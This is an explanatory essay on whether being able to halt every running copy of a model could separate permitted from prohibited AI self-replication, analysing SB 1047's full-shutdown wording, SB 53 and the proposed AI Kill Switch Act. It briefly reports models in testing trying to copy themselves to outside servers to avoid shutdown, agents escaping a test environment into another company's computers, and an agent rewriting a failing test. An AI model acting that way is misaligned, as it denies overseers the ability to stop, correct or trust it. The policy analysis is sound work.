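# Full shutdown of every running copy as a test of permitted AI replication

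## What does it mean to be able to stop every running copy of an AI model?

In debates about AI safety, self-replication means an AI system setting up working copies of itself on other computers. Scientists and policy groups have proposed banning it, largely because people might be unable to switch off a system that had spread beyond their reach. But AI companies routinely copy their own models, because one copy of a popular model cannot serve all its users. A ban on self-replication must therefore distinguish this routine copying from the kind its supporters fear. One possible criterion is the shutdown test, which permits copying as long as the developer (the company that trained the model) can find and halt every copy.

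The closest legal model for this test is the "full shutdown" requirement in SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to stop a model, but it did not define replication. Using a shutdown requirement to distinguish permitted from prohibited copying extends SB 1047 and other shutdown laws, and should not be attributed to them.

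### Weights, copies and sessions

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is useful. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run it.

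A stored copy of a model is a file on a disk that does nothing by itself. A running copy, or instance, exists once software has loaded the weights onto hardware and the model is producing output. Any number of running copies can be started from one stored copy, and stopping them all does not delete the file. Developers routinely accumulate stored copies because training spreads many copies of the weights across different hardware and saves many snapshots. Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove to outsiders that every copy is gone. The shutdown test does not require that proof because it covers only running copies.

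An agent session is a single task that a model carries out, such as fixing a fault in a program. It alternates between calling the model to choose the next step and carrying out that step. In the deployed sessions studied in *Held While Waiting* (2026), the median session had nine steps, and the median call to the model took 2.74 seconds. A running copy can serve several sessions at once, and it can serve others while one session is busy with something else. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a small example, in which Amazon's hosting service spreads requests over one to eight running copies, each processing requests in batches. The much larger platform in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) has over 1,000 running copies of various models on over 10,000 GPUs, and a two-week sample of its traffic contained 948,400 sessions.

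Each session may hold its own software environment, an isolated workspace where the agent's commands run. An environment doesn't count as a running copy of the model, because the weights are elsewhere. In a simulation for *Held While Waiting*, 1,000 simultaneous sessions held about 1,008 environments if the operator closed each session promptly, and 28 times as many if the sessions stayed open until a fifteen-minute timeout.

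When people say an AI has "copied itself", it may not have started a new running copy of the model. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a 2030 scenario in which an AI assistant launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and they ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. That question is hard to answer for the purpose of legal responsibility, which is their concern. But the swarm might involve no new running copy, because the seventeen new sessions could share an instance that was already running and serving other customers.

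A session can also continue after the copy it started on has stopped, which is why the test covers every running copy. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal to identify an AI individual with a "thread", a sequence of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Such handovers happen whether or not the proposal is right, so halting one copy may only move the task to another. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stopping one instance of any automated system stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or somebody can interrupt them too.

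### Copies that come and go with demand

The number of running copies is rarely steady, because people use AI models more at some hours than at others. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a production service where daily and weekly cycles persisted all year, alongside slower changes in total demand. For one workload in *Cap-and-Track* (2026), serving an average hour's requests as they arrived took 25 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU, while the busiest hour would have taken 99.

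An operator could keep the same model loaded on all 99 chips around the clock, but most of them would then sit idle most of the time. Serving systems therefore add and remove capacity as demand changes. *CoCoScale* (2026) explains that they usually do this by deploying or removing entire replicas, the engineers' word for running copies. Under the default rules in *Autoscaling*, Hugging Face's guide for customers of its model-hosting service, software automatically adds a copy when GPU use across the existing ones has averaged 80 percent over one minute. Customers can also let the number of copies fall to zero after an hour without requests, and the next request then starts a copy again.

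New copies in *Cap-and-Track* took a median of 136 to 159 seconds, depending on the workload, to load the model and begin serving. One fleet grew from about 154 copies to 302 in a little over three weeks. Over sixteen days, the fleet's shared pool of machines also took hardware back from its copies 4,163 times, or about 260 times a day. No person could sensibly approve each of these events, and nobody considers them an AI escaping.

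### Why a ban needs a dividing line

The proposed bans do not clearly allow this routine. One of the best-known comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which scientists discuss the risks of advanced AI. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would forbid any AI system to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and explicitly covers exact copies. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), a group of AI experts wrote that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", but the same article also uses the phrase "unauthorized self-replication". The two phrases differ because copies that start automatically under an operator's standing instructions are authorised, even though no person has decided on each one.

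In ordinary service, separate software copies the model, but a model given control of that software can make the copies itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test of this. It defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, weights included, on other machines "without human supervision". The researchers gave an agent the commands for Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many computers, along with some internal documentation, and put the service under heavy load. The agent counted as having self-replicated if it noticed the overload, launched new replicas and confirmed that the service had recovered. The researchers measured risk by the rate at which agents completed this sequence.

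An on-call engineer would describe the same sequence as scaling up. The follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds a more worrying setting, in which an automated process repeatedly terminates the agent by shutting down deployed services to reclaim resources. Extra copies might then serve to keep the agent running. But a replica launched for that reason could look the same in the logs as one launched to shorten a queue.

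The World Economic Forum group wanted any prohibited behaviour to be "well-defined and measurable", so someone has to choose what to measure. A regulator could check who started a copy, or whether a person approved it. Under the shutdown test, the regulator would instead check whether the developer can still shut down every running copy, regardless of who started or approved it.

### The test, and who has proposed it

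To pass the test, a developer must be able to identify each running copy and where it is running, since a reliable total is not enough. The developer must also be able to halt every copy, so that none produces output for anyone. Closing a service to its users does not necessarily halt every copy. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic withdrew two of its models from everyone after the US government ordered it in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from them. A withdrawal like that could leave copies running inside the company, and those copies would still count under the test.

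Listing the running copies of a model and halting them are separate abilities. A developer may learn from a news story that a university is running its published model, but have no means of stopping it. It may also cut the power to a building and halt copies that nobody had listed, but without a list it cannot tell whether the power cut stopped every copy.

No published author appears to have proposed full shutdown as a test of which AI replication to permit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a related proposal in *AI Regulation* (2023), his opening statement at a US Senate hearing. He called for a mandatory kill switch, to be used whenever an AI system replicates itself or breaks into another computer. Under his proposal, replication triggers shutdown, whereas the shutdown test would permit replication if every copy could be shut down. He did not suggest an exception for copies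 that a developer could halt. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted for the same hearing, lists self-replication among the behaviours that should get a system withdrawn from the market immediately.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposed legal framework for AI agents, also contains something close to the listing demand. Agents could replicate only if each new one was registered at the moment of its creation. The framework covers more than the shutdown test does, since it also counts subagents with a different function from their parent, many of which would be only sessions. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that none of its mechanisms prevents someone from replicating an open-weight model, which anyone may download, on hardware outside the scheme.

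### Two versions of the test

How much the test demands depends on whose copies it covers. A little notation helps to keep this straight. At any given moment, let

- **R** be the set of all running copies of a model, anywhere in the world;
- **C** be the copies that the developer controls;
- **K** be the copies that the developer knows of;
- **S** be the copies that the developer can halt within a fixed deadline.

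The *universal version* of the test covers every running copy, whoever holds it. It requires

R ⊆ K ∩ S,

which reads: every member of R is also in both K and S. The *custody version* covers only copies in the developer's custody, possession or control, and requires

R ∩ C ⊆ K ∩ S.

The custody version resembles SB 1047. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, full shutdown extended to models and derivatives (roughly, modified or unmodified copies) "controlled by the developer", which excluded copies in other people's hands once the developer had released the model's weights. The universal version has no such limit and is closer to what "stop every copy" suggests to most people.

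Two of these sets depend heavily on time. S depends on the deadline, because a copy that the developer can halt within a day, after some telephone calls, may be impossible to halt within ten minutes. The test as stated doesn't specify a deadline. R changes automatically as demand rises and falls. If a new copy takes two and a half minutes to load, a complete list made at noon can be wrong by 12:03. C depends mostly on how one interprets "control", and a contract could arguably put a copy in C even if the developer had no technical means of halting it.

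### An illustrative fleet

Suppose a developer's model has 10,000 running copies (the figures here are invented). The developer runs 6,000 itself, on machines it owns or rents. Cloud partners, which host the model on their own machines and sell access to it, run 2,500. Another 1,000 run on customers' premises, for instance in a bank that will not let its data leave the building. Strangers run the last 500, using public or stolen weights.

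| Where the copies run | Running copies | Universal version | Custody version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines the developer owns or rents | 6,000 | List and halt all | List and halt all |
| Cloud partners' machines | 2,500 | List and halt all | Only those the developer controls |
| Customers' premises | 1,000 | List and halt all | Only those the developer controls |
| Strangers' machines | 500 | List and halt all | None |
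| **Copies covered** | **10,000** | **10,000** | **6,000 to 9,500** |

The universal version requires the developer to know of all 10,000 copies and be able to halt each one before the deadline. The developer fails if it can do this for 9,500 but doesn't know where the strangers' 500 copies are.

The same developer might pass under the custody version, which clearly covers the 6,000 copies on its own or rented machines and excludes the strangers' 500. Whether it covers the other 3,500 depends on what "control" means, so the developer must list and halt as few as 6,000 copies or as many as 9,500. The standard is still strict for the copies it covers, because a developer that had lost track of ten copies on its rented machines would fail even though it could account for 99.8 percent of the 6,000.

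The two versions also differ in which new copies they cover. If another thousand people download published weights and each start one copy, the total covered by the universal version rises to 11,000, while the total covered by the custody version stays the same.

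## What did California's SB 1047 require, and how did its wording change?

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, to prevent disasters involving the largest AI models, such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows ten amended versions between March 20 and August 22. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29.

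Most of the duties fell on developers of "covered models", which were very expensive to train. Many duties also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies as well as modified ones. A developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and the drafters rewrote the definition of that term at least three times, each time changing whose copies it covered.

### Four definitions of full shutdown

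The April 16 version of SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer or storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The April 8 version used the same words. The definition also covered devices "remotely provided by agreement", so it included copies on machines rented from a cloud company. The mention of storage devices added little, because a stored copy is not running and the definition did not require anyone to delete it.

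How much the phrase "custody, control, or possession" limits the requirement depends on whose custody is meant. The bill defined a "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, and nearly every computer outside government is in the custody of one of those. Read literally, the April text required a developer that had published its weights to be able to stop copies on strangers' machines, which is close to the universal version of the shutdown test. The drafters may not have intended this. They also used "full shutdown" for a separate duty on companies that run computing clusters, so "a person" may have meant whoever owed the duty.

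The California Legislature's June 5 version settled that point by replacing "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". A nonderivative model is the original, as opposed to a copy or a modified version. The definition no longer covered a hobbyist or a bank running a copy in its own server room. It still covered large cloud companies, even if the developer had no control over their machines. A computing cluster had to have fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes tens of thousands of H100 chips.

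The June 5 version also excluded copies of a covered model if the licensor had no discretion over who received the licence and the parties had not negotiated it separately. The usual open-weight licence meets both conditions, because anyone who accepts the standard terms may download the model. If a university ran a downloaded model on a large commercial cluster, the copy would have counted because the cluster operator had custody of it, but the licence excluded it. The exclusion didn't apply to a cloud partner with a negotiated contract. It didn't apply to a stolen copy either, since the thief had no licence, so a stolen copy on a large commercial cluster still counted even if the developer didn't know it was there.

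Less than two weeks later, a committee proposed starting again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing on June 18, set out a new definition, under which full shutdown meant ending the operation of "any of the following":

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model;
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer".

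This change explicitly included training runs for the first time. It also removed the references to custody, possession and cluster operators, along with the licence exclusion. The only remaining limit was control, which the bill never defined.

The proposed wording had two weak points. First, "any of" could suggest that stopping a training run was enough, even if thousands of copies were still serving customers. Second, only the third item, on derivatives, was limited to what the developer controlled. The committee meant to exclude published copies that the developer could not control, and the third item did exclude them, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. But a downloaded copy is also the covered model in ordinary speech, and the second item, on the covered model, had no such limit. Software has no original in the way a painting does, so it is hard to say which running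 copy the second item referred to.

The California Legislature's enrolled text, which went to the governor, fixed both problems by changing "any of" to "all of" and the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer". The second change came between the June 18 committee text and the final votes, when the Legislature published four amended versions, dated June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. The August versions followed a round of amendments. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that these amendments came out of conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups.

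The table applies each definition literally to five kinds of running copy.

| Where the copy runs | April 16 | June 5 | June 18 (committee) | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own or rented machines | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cloud partner's large cluster, negotiated contract | Covered | Covered | If the developer controls it | If the developer controls it |
| Customer's own small server room | Covered | Not covered | If the developer controls it | If the developer controls it |
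| Stranger's server, published weights | Covered | Not covered | Probably not | Not covered |
| Large commercial cluster, stolen weights | Covered | Covered | Probably not | Not covered |

The enrolled text still referred to copies controlled by "a" developer. Taken literally, this could require one company to be able to stop copies that another developer controlled. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* uses "the developer" instead, which is almost certainly what the drafters meant.

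### What the enrolled bill required

Section 22603(a)(2) of the California Legislature's enrolled text required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. In earlier versions, this duty ended if the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", which required the developer to give reasonable assurance that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The June committee amendments removed the exemption, so a developer needed the capability even for a covered model that seemed harmless.

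This requirement applied to training and did not limit how many copies of a model a developer could run. A developer that began training without the shutdown capability would have broken the rule before any copies existed. The word "replicate" appears once in the bill's chapter on AI models, in a passage about outsiders repeating a developer's safety tests. The bill came closest to addressing AI replication in its reporting rule, which required developers to report certain safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included the theft or "escape" of a model's weights, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

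The bill also did not require a list of running copies. The custody version of the shutdown test requires R ∩ C ⊆ K ∩ S, but the enrolled bill required only R ∩ C ⊆ S, so being able to cut the power to every building might have been enough. Developers had to be able to carry out the shutdown "promptly", but the bill set no specific time limit. According to the section-by-section summary, they could choose their own method.

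A developer carrying out a shutdown also had to consider, "as appropriate", whether the shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. If a power company depended on a model, for example, the developer might have warned the company first or stopped the copies it used last. Developers still had to be capable of a full shutdown, and the provision left open how to weigh a blackout against the danger that prompted the shutdown. The June committee text had no such provision.

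The bill also did not specify when a developer must shut a model down. Section 22603(a)(3)(H) required the developer to set out those conditions itself, "in detail", in a safety and security protocol. The developer then had to follow its protocol, so if it had promised to shut down after a theft of weights, for example, it would have been required to do so. It had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed and show the Attorney General the full version on request. From 2026, the bill also required a yearly outside audit of the developer's compliance.

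The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that lacked a working shutdown capability, but had caused no such harm or threat, risked a court order to comply but probably not a fine. The committee's June version had listed a court-ordered full shutdown and deletion of the weights among the remedies. The enrolled text listed neither, though it allowed injunctions and any other relief that a court thought appropriate.

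Under section 22604(a)(6), cluster operators had a separate duty when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. They needed written policies and procedures for promptly shutting down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". This covered the customer's machines, whatever models they were running. An earlier version limited the duty to emergencies, but the enrolled text removed that limit. Fines started at up to $50,000 for a first violation.

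This duty partly made up for dropping cluster operators from the definition of full shutdown, because the operator would still have been able to stop a large customer's copies. But the bill gave the model's developer no right to demand this. The duty also didn't cover small customers, even though a few GPUs are enough to run a copy. The size test was loose too, because it set no period over which to measure a customer's use. The bill's threshold for a covered model was 10^26 operations. A cluster that only just met the definition would perform that many in about eleven and a half days at its theoretical maximum, and a much smaller group of machines would eventually reach the same total.

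### Which models were large enough

Until 2027, the bill covered a newly trained model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The cost was based on average cloud prices when training began, as reasonably assessed by the developer. The April text had no cost condition. It also covered models trained with less computing power if they could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024.

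The two conditions coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. Above that price, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations meets the cost condition automatically. If the price fell to 50 cents, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered, so falling prices would gradually have increased the amount of computing required. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have set the computing threshold, but only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection foresaw this problem and suggested that lawmakers might one day need to revise the figure. In June 2024 it estimated that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold, so as far as the committee knew, the shutdown duty would have applied only to future models.

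Fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to more data, could also create a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then became the new model's developer and had to be able to shut it down.

### A copy fine-tuned for $1 million

Suppose a developer spends $1 million fine-tuning a covered model for legal work and runs 500 copies of the result on its own machines. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, that buys 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the amount needed to create a new covered model. The legal model would therefore presumably count as a derivative of the old one, with all 500 copies subject to full shutdown.

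The California Legislature's enrolled text listed four kinds of derivative, and the legal model fits them surprisingly badly:

1. *An unmodified copy.* The developer has modified this one.
2. *A copy with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning".* Fine-tuning is the only modification here.
3. *A fine-tuned copy.* The fine-tuning must use no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. The legal model meets the first condition and, on the obvious reading, fails the second.
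4. *A copy combined with other software.* This may apply, since a model needs other software to serve anyone.

On the obvious reading of the third item, a $12 million fine-tune could be a derivative while a $1 million fine-tune was not. It is hard to see why anyone would want that. The definition could also have left out many copies, because developers routinely fine-tune a model before offering it to the public, and customers mostly use fine-tuned copies. A developer might answer that this fine-tuning is part of the original training, but the bill did not say where training ends.

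The drafting history suggests that the cost wording in the third item was a mistake. The committee's June text had no dollar figure there, so the legal model would clearly have been a derivative. Someone later added cost wording that closely matches the wording in the definition of a covered model, where it makes sense because an expensive fine-tune is supposed to create a new covered model. In the definition of a derivative, the cost condition should have been reversed.

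The section-by-section summary of the bill describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and says that anyone who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of computing power has no obligations as a developer. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read the bill as making the original developer responsible for fine-tunes below that figure.

A court could probably have reached the same result. It might have read "the cost of which" as describing the 3 × 10^25 threshold, so that any fine-tune below the threshold counted, however cheap. Or it could have relied on the fourth item, because a copy in service is almost always combined with other software. Courts also tend to avoid readings that produce absurd results. But a rule about stopping every copy should not depend on a judge fixing its definition of a copy, so anyone borrowing SB 1047's wording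 for a replication test would need to rewrite this part.

Before June, the bill had the opposite problem. It exempted derivatives from most of its requirements, and its definition of a derivative included unmodified copies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The committee's amendments closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

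### The open-source objection

The shutdown requirement worried people who publish models for others to download. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". The Chamber called the June 5 licence exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and inadequate in any case.

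The worry made sense under the April wording. A developer that publishes weights generally cannot stop the copies other people make. The bill made the ability to carry out a full shutdown a condition of training, so if full shutdown covered those copies, the bill would in effect have banned the open release of any covered model.

In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models "they themselves control". It said a developer could build this capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, without changing the model. The committee also assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The supporters' summary likewise said that the requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Lawfare still described a "kill-switch"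 requirement when it looked back at SB 1047 after a successor bill had passed.

The reply on shutdown was sound, and the enrolled definition supports it. The Chamber's complaint about liability was harder to answer. Other duties in the bill applied to derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and it could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. The committee doubted that developers could guarantee a model's safety after others had fine-tuned it. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, roughly 65 million times fewer, could start to change a model's behaviour.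 Yet the original developer remained responsible until someone had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third of the computing power used to train it.

The compromise also makes the bill awkward to use as a replication test. Publishing a model's weights would have reduced the share of its copies that the developer had to be able to shut down, because the shutdown duty did not cover copies that strangers made from a lawful release. The rules on unreasonable risk might, however, have prevented the release of a dangerous model.

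### The veto and the successor bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. None of these objections concerned whether developers should be able to stop their models, so the veto is weak evidence of how the shutdown requirement would have fared by itself.

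Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on them and relied mainly on disclosure. As amended on July 8, it required large developers to publish how they would respond to a critical safety incident, but did not specifically mention shutdown. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), proposed an addition that would have required developers to disclose whether they had "the ability to promptly shut down copies" of models they "owned and controlled".

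The committee stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the amendment did not require developers to be able to shut down their copies, so a developer could have complied by publishing the answer "no". The amendment left out open-weight models on the ground that they "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance". Even so, it would have given the public a plain statement from each large developer about whether it could stop its own copies, which SB 1047 did not guarantee. SB 1047's protocols had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, but developers could remove parts of the published version to protect trade secrets or public safety.

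Lawmakers later dropped the disclosure. The Assembly rewrote the bill on September 5, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of September 11 lists "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the many ways lawmakers had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, though the analysis does not single out shutdown. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls SB 53 the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

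The item that had contained the shutdown question reads only "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" in the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Large developers must publish their approach to such incidents, which include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They may mention shutdown when describing their approach, but the required disclosures do not include whether they could stop the model.

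## Which later laws and proposals require the power to stop a model?

California ended up with no shutdown requirement, but members of Congress revived the idea in the summer of 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to remain able to shut down their most expensive systems. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. Perez reported that Congress had enacted no law for stopping AI systems as of October 4.

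The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contains provisions for stopping AI systems. The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, issued the non-binding Universal Guidelines for AI in 2018. The table compares these measures by who must be able to stop a system, which copies the requirement covers, what triggers a stop, and how anyone would verify it.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop | Copies covered | Trigger | Proof |
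|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Large companies that operate and host a costly system | Those "of such covered entity" | An incident that has already occurred | Company's confirmation, then a government audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Nobody in advance, but developers must obey orders | The developer's own, and those of anyone knowingly acting with it | Imminent catastrophic risk | No dedicated check |
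| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | The system that person oversees | The overseer's judgment | Assessment before sale |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Its own use | Reason to think the system poses a risk | Logs and notice to authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The provider of a general-purpose model | Copies on the EU market | A request from the European Commission | Commission evaluations and fines |
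| Universal Guidelines | The institution that established the system | The whole system | Loss of human control | None specified |

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. Lieu's office published the text as a draft dated July 13, so the introduced version may differ in its details.

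The Kill Switch draft covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same figure but fixed the price at the start of training, while the draft doesn't say when to measure it. If the price of computing halved, computing power that had cost $150 million would cost only $75 million, and the system's owner could argue that the law no longer covered it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close that gap when updating the definitions, which the draft requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

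The Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would also write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop "inference", which means running the trained model to produce output;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
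- shut the system down.

Stopping inference is the closest match to halting every running copy. Terminating users' access is weaker, because copies could keep working inside the company. The draft does not define "shut down", but the term presumably covers more than stopping inference, since the draft lists the two separately. It might include ending a training run, which SB 1047 mentioned explicitly.

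*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, says companies would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut" down AI systems. The draft lists throttling, or slowing a system, among the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules, not among the four required abilities. The graduated measures also include disabling one capability and moving dependent operations to a backup system. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

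The binding rules are due within 90 days of enactment, but the agency has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for how to shut a system down. A company might therefore have to build the capability before those standards are available.

### A company that only publishes weights

The announcement uses the term "covered developers", but the draft's definition does not depend on who trained the model. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates a covered system, or something that incorporates one; makes that system available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism; and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

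A company that trains an expensive model and only posts the weights for download would fail at least two of these conditions, though it could satisfy the first if it also runs the model internally. A download page is hard to describe as a "similar mechanism" to an interface or hosted service, because those keep the model on the company's machines, while a download gives the recipient a copy to run independently. Free weights also bring in little direct revenue. The company would therefore have no duty to be able to stop any copy, including those on its own computers.

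The bill might still apply to a company that sells access to those published weights. If a cloud provider hosted the model and earned $500 million from it in a year, it would be a covered entity even though it had trained nothing. This is sensible, since the provider can halt the copies on its machines and the original developer usually can't. But a hundred smaller hosts earning $50 million each would all be exempt, although together they would earn $5 billion from the model.

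The Secretary could change this result by rule. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", and so could decide to cover publishers of open weights. The Secretary would then have to decide what to require of a company that has no technical means of reaching other people's copies. The draft also exempts anyone who operates a system or offers it to others only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

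### Whose copies are "of such covered entity"?

The first ability a qualifying company must have is to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity". The other three required abilities refer back to the same technology. How many copies the company must be able to stop depends on the quoted phrase, which has at least two plausible readings.

On the narrow reading, a system is "of" the company that operates it. In the earlier hypothetical fleet of 10,000 copies, the developer would have to be able to stop the 6,000 on machines it owns or rents. Each cloud partner would have to be able to stop its share of the other 2,500 hosted copies, but only if it earned enough from the model. Nobody would have to be able to stop the 1,000 copies on customers' premises, because a customer that runs the model for its own staff, such as a bank, doesn't offer it to third parties.

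On the broad reading, a system is "of" the company that made or owns it, wherever it runs. The developer would have to be able to stop copies run by partners and customers, and perhaps the 500 copies run by strangers. This requirement is close to the universal version of the shutdown test. A company that sold hosted access to a model and also published its weights could not comply, so the bill would in effect forbid it from publishing them.

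The rest of the draft has evidence for both readings. The definition of a covered entity depends on operating and hosting, and a host is the obvious party to suspend an account, which favours the narrow reading. But a company that receives an emergency order must notify "each operator or user" of the technology, which implies that other people may operate a system that the bill still treats as the company's.

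The narrow reading seems more likely, because a court would hesitate to interpret so few words as imposing an impossible duty. Still, SB 1047's drafters needed several attempts to settle on "controlled by", and the Kill Switch draft has no such phrase. The draft doesn't mention copies or derivatives either, so it is also unclear whether a customer's fine-tuned version counts as the same technology.

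### Incidents, tests and self-copying

The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
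- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is very broad, since an AI agent that rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which in the case of the rewritten test might mean issuing no order.

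The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that obtains access to its own weights without authorisation. A model that stole its weights and started a copy on an outside server would almost certainly meet this description, so the government could order the company to shut it down. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, raises this danger in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He says that models in controlled testing tried to "copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid being shut down".

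But the bill treats the theft as a reason to stop the model, much as Russell's proposal treats replication. It does not say that copying is acceptable while the company can stop the copies. It could also miss some self-copying, because an agent that the company had put in charge of its scaling software could start more copies without unauthorised access to the weights. The Secretary would then have to rely on the bill's general words about unintended goals.

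The draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws, and without an exclusion every successful safety test could count as an incident. The exclusion causes difficulty when a test gets out of hand. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The announcement gives this incident as a reason for the bill, even though it began as a structured test.

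It is unclear whether the draft's exclusion for testing would cover OpenAI's evaluation, in which agents left the test environment. The draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents were no longer in one after they left. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that its evaluation was still structured, however badly it went. The sponsors surely meant the draft to cover such a case, and they could ensure that it does by ending the exclusion when a system gets outside the test environment.

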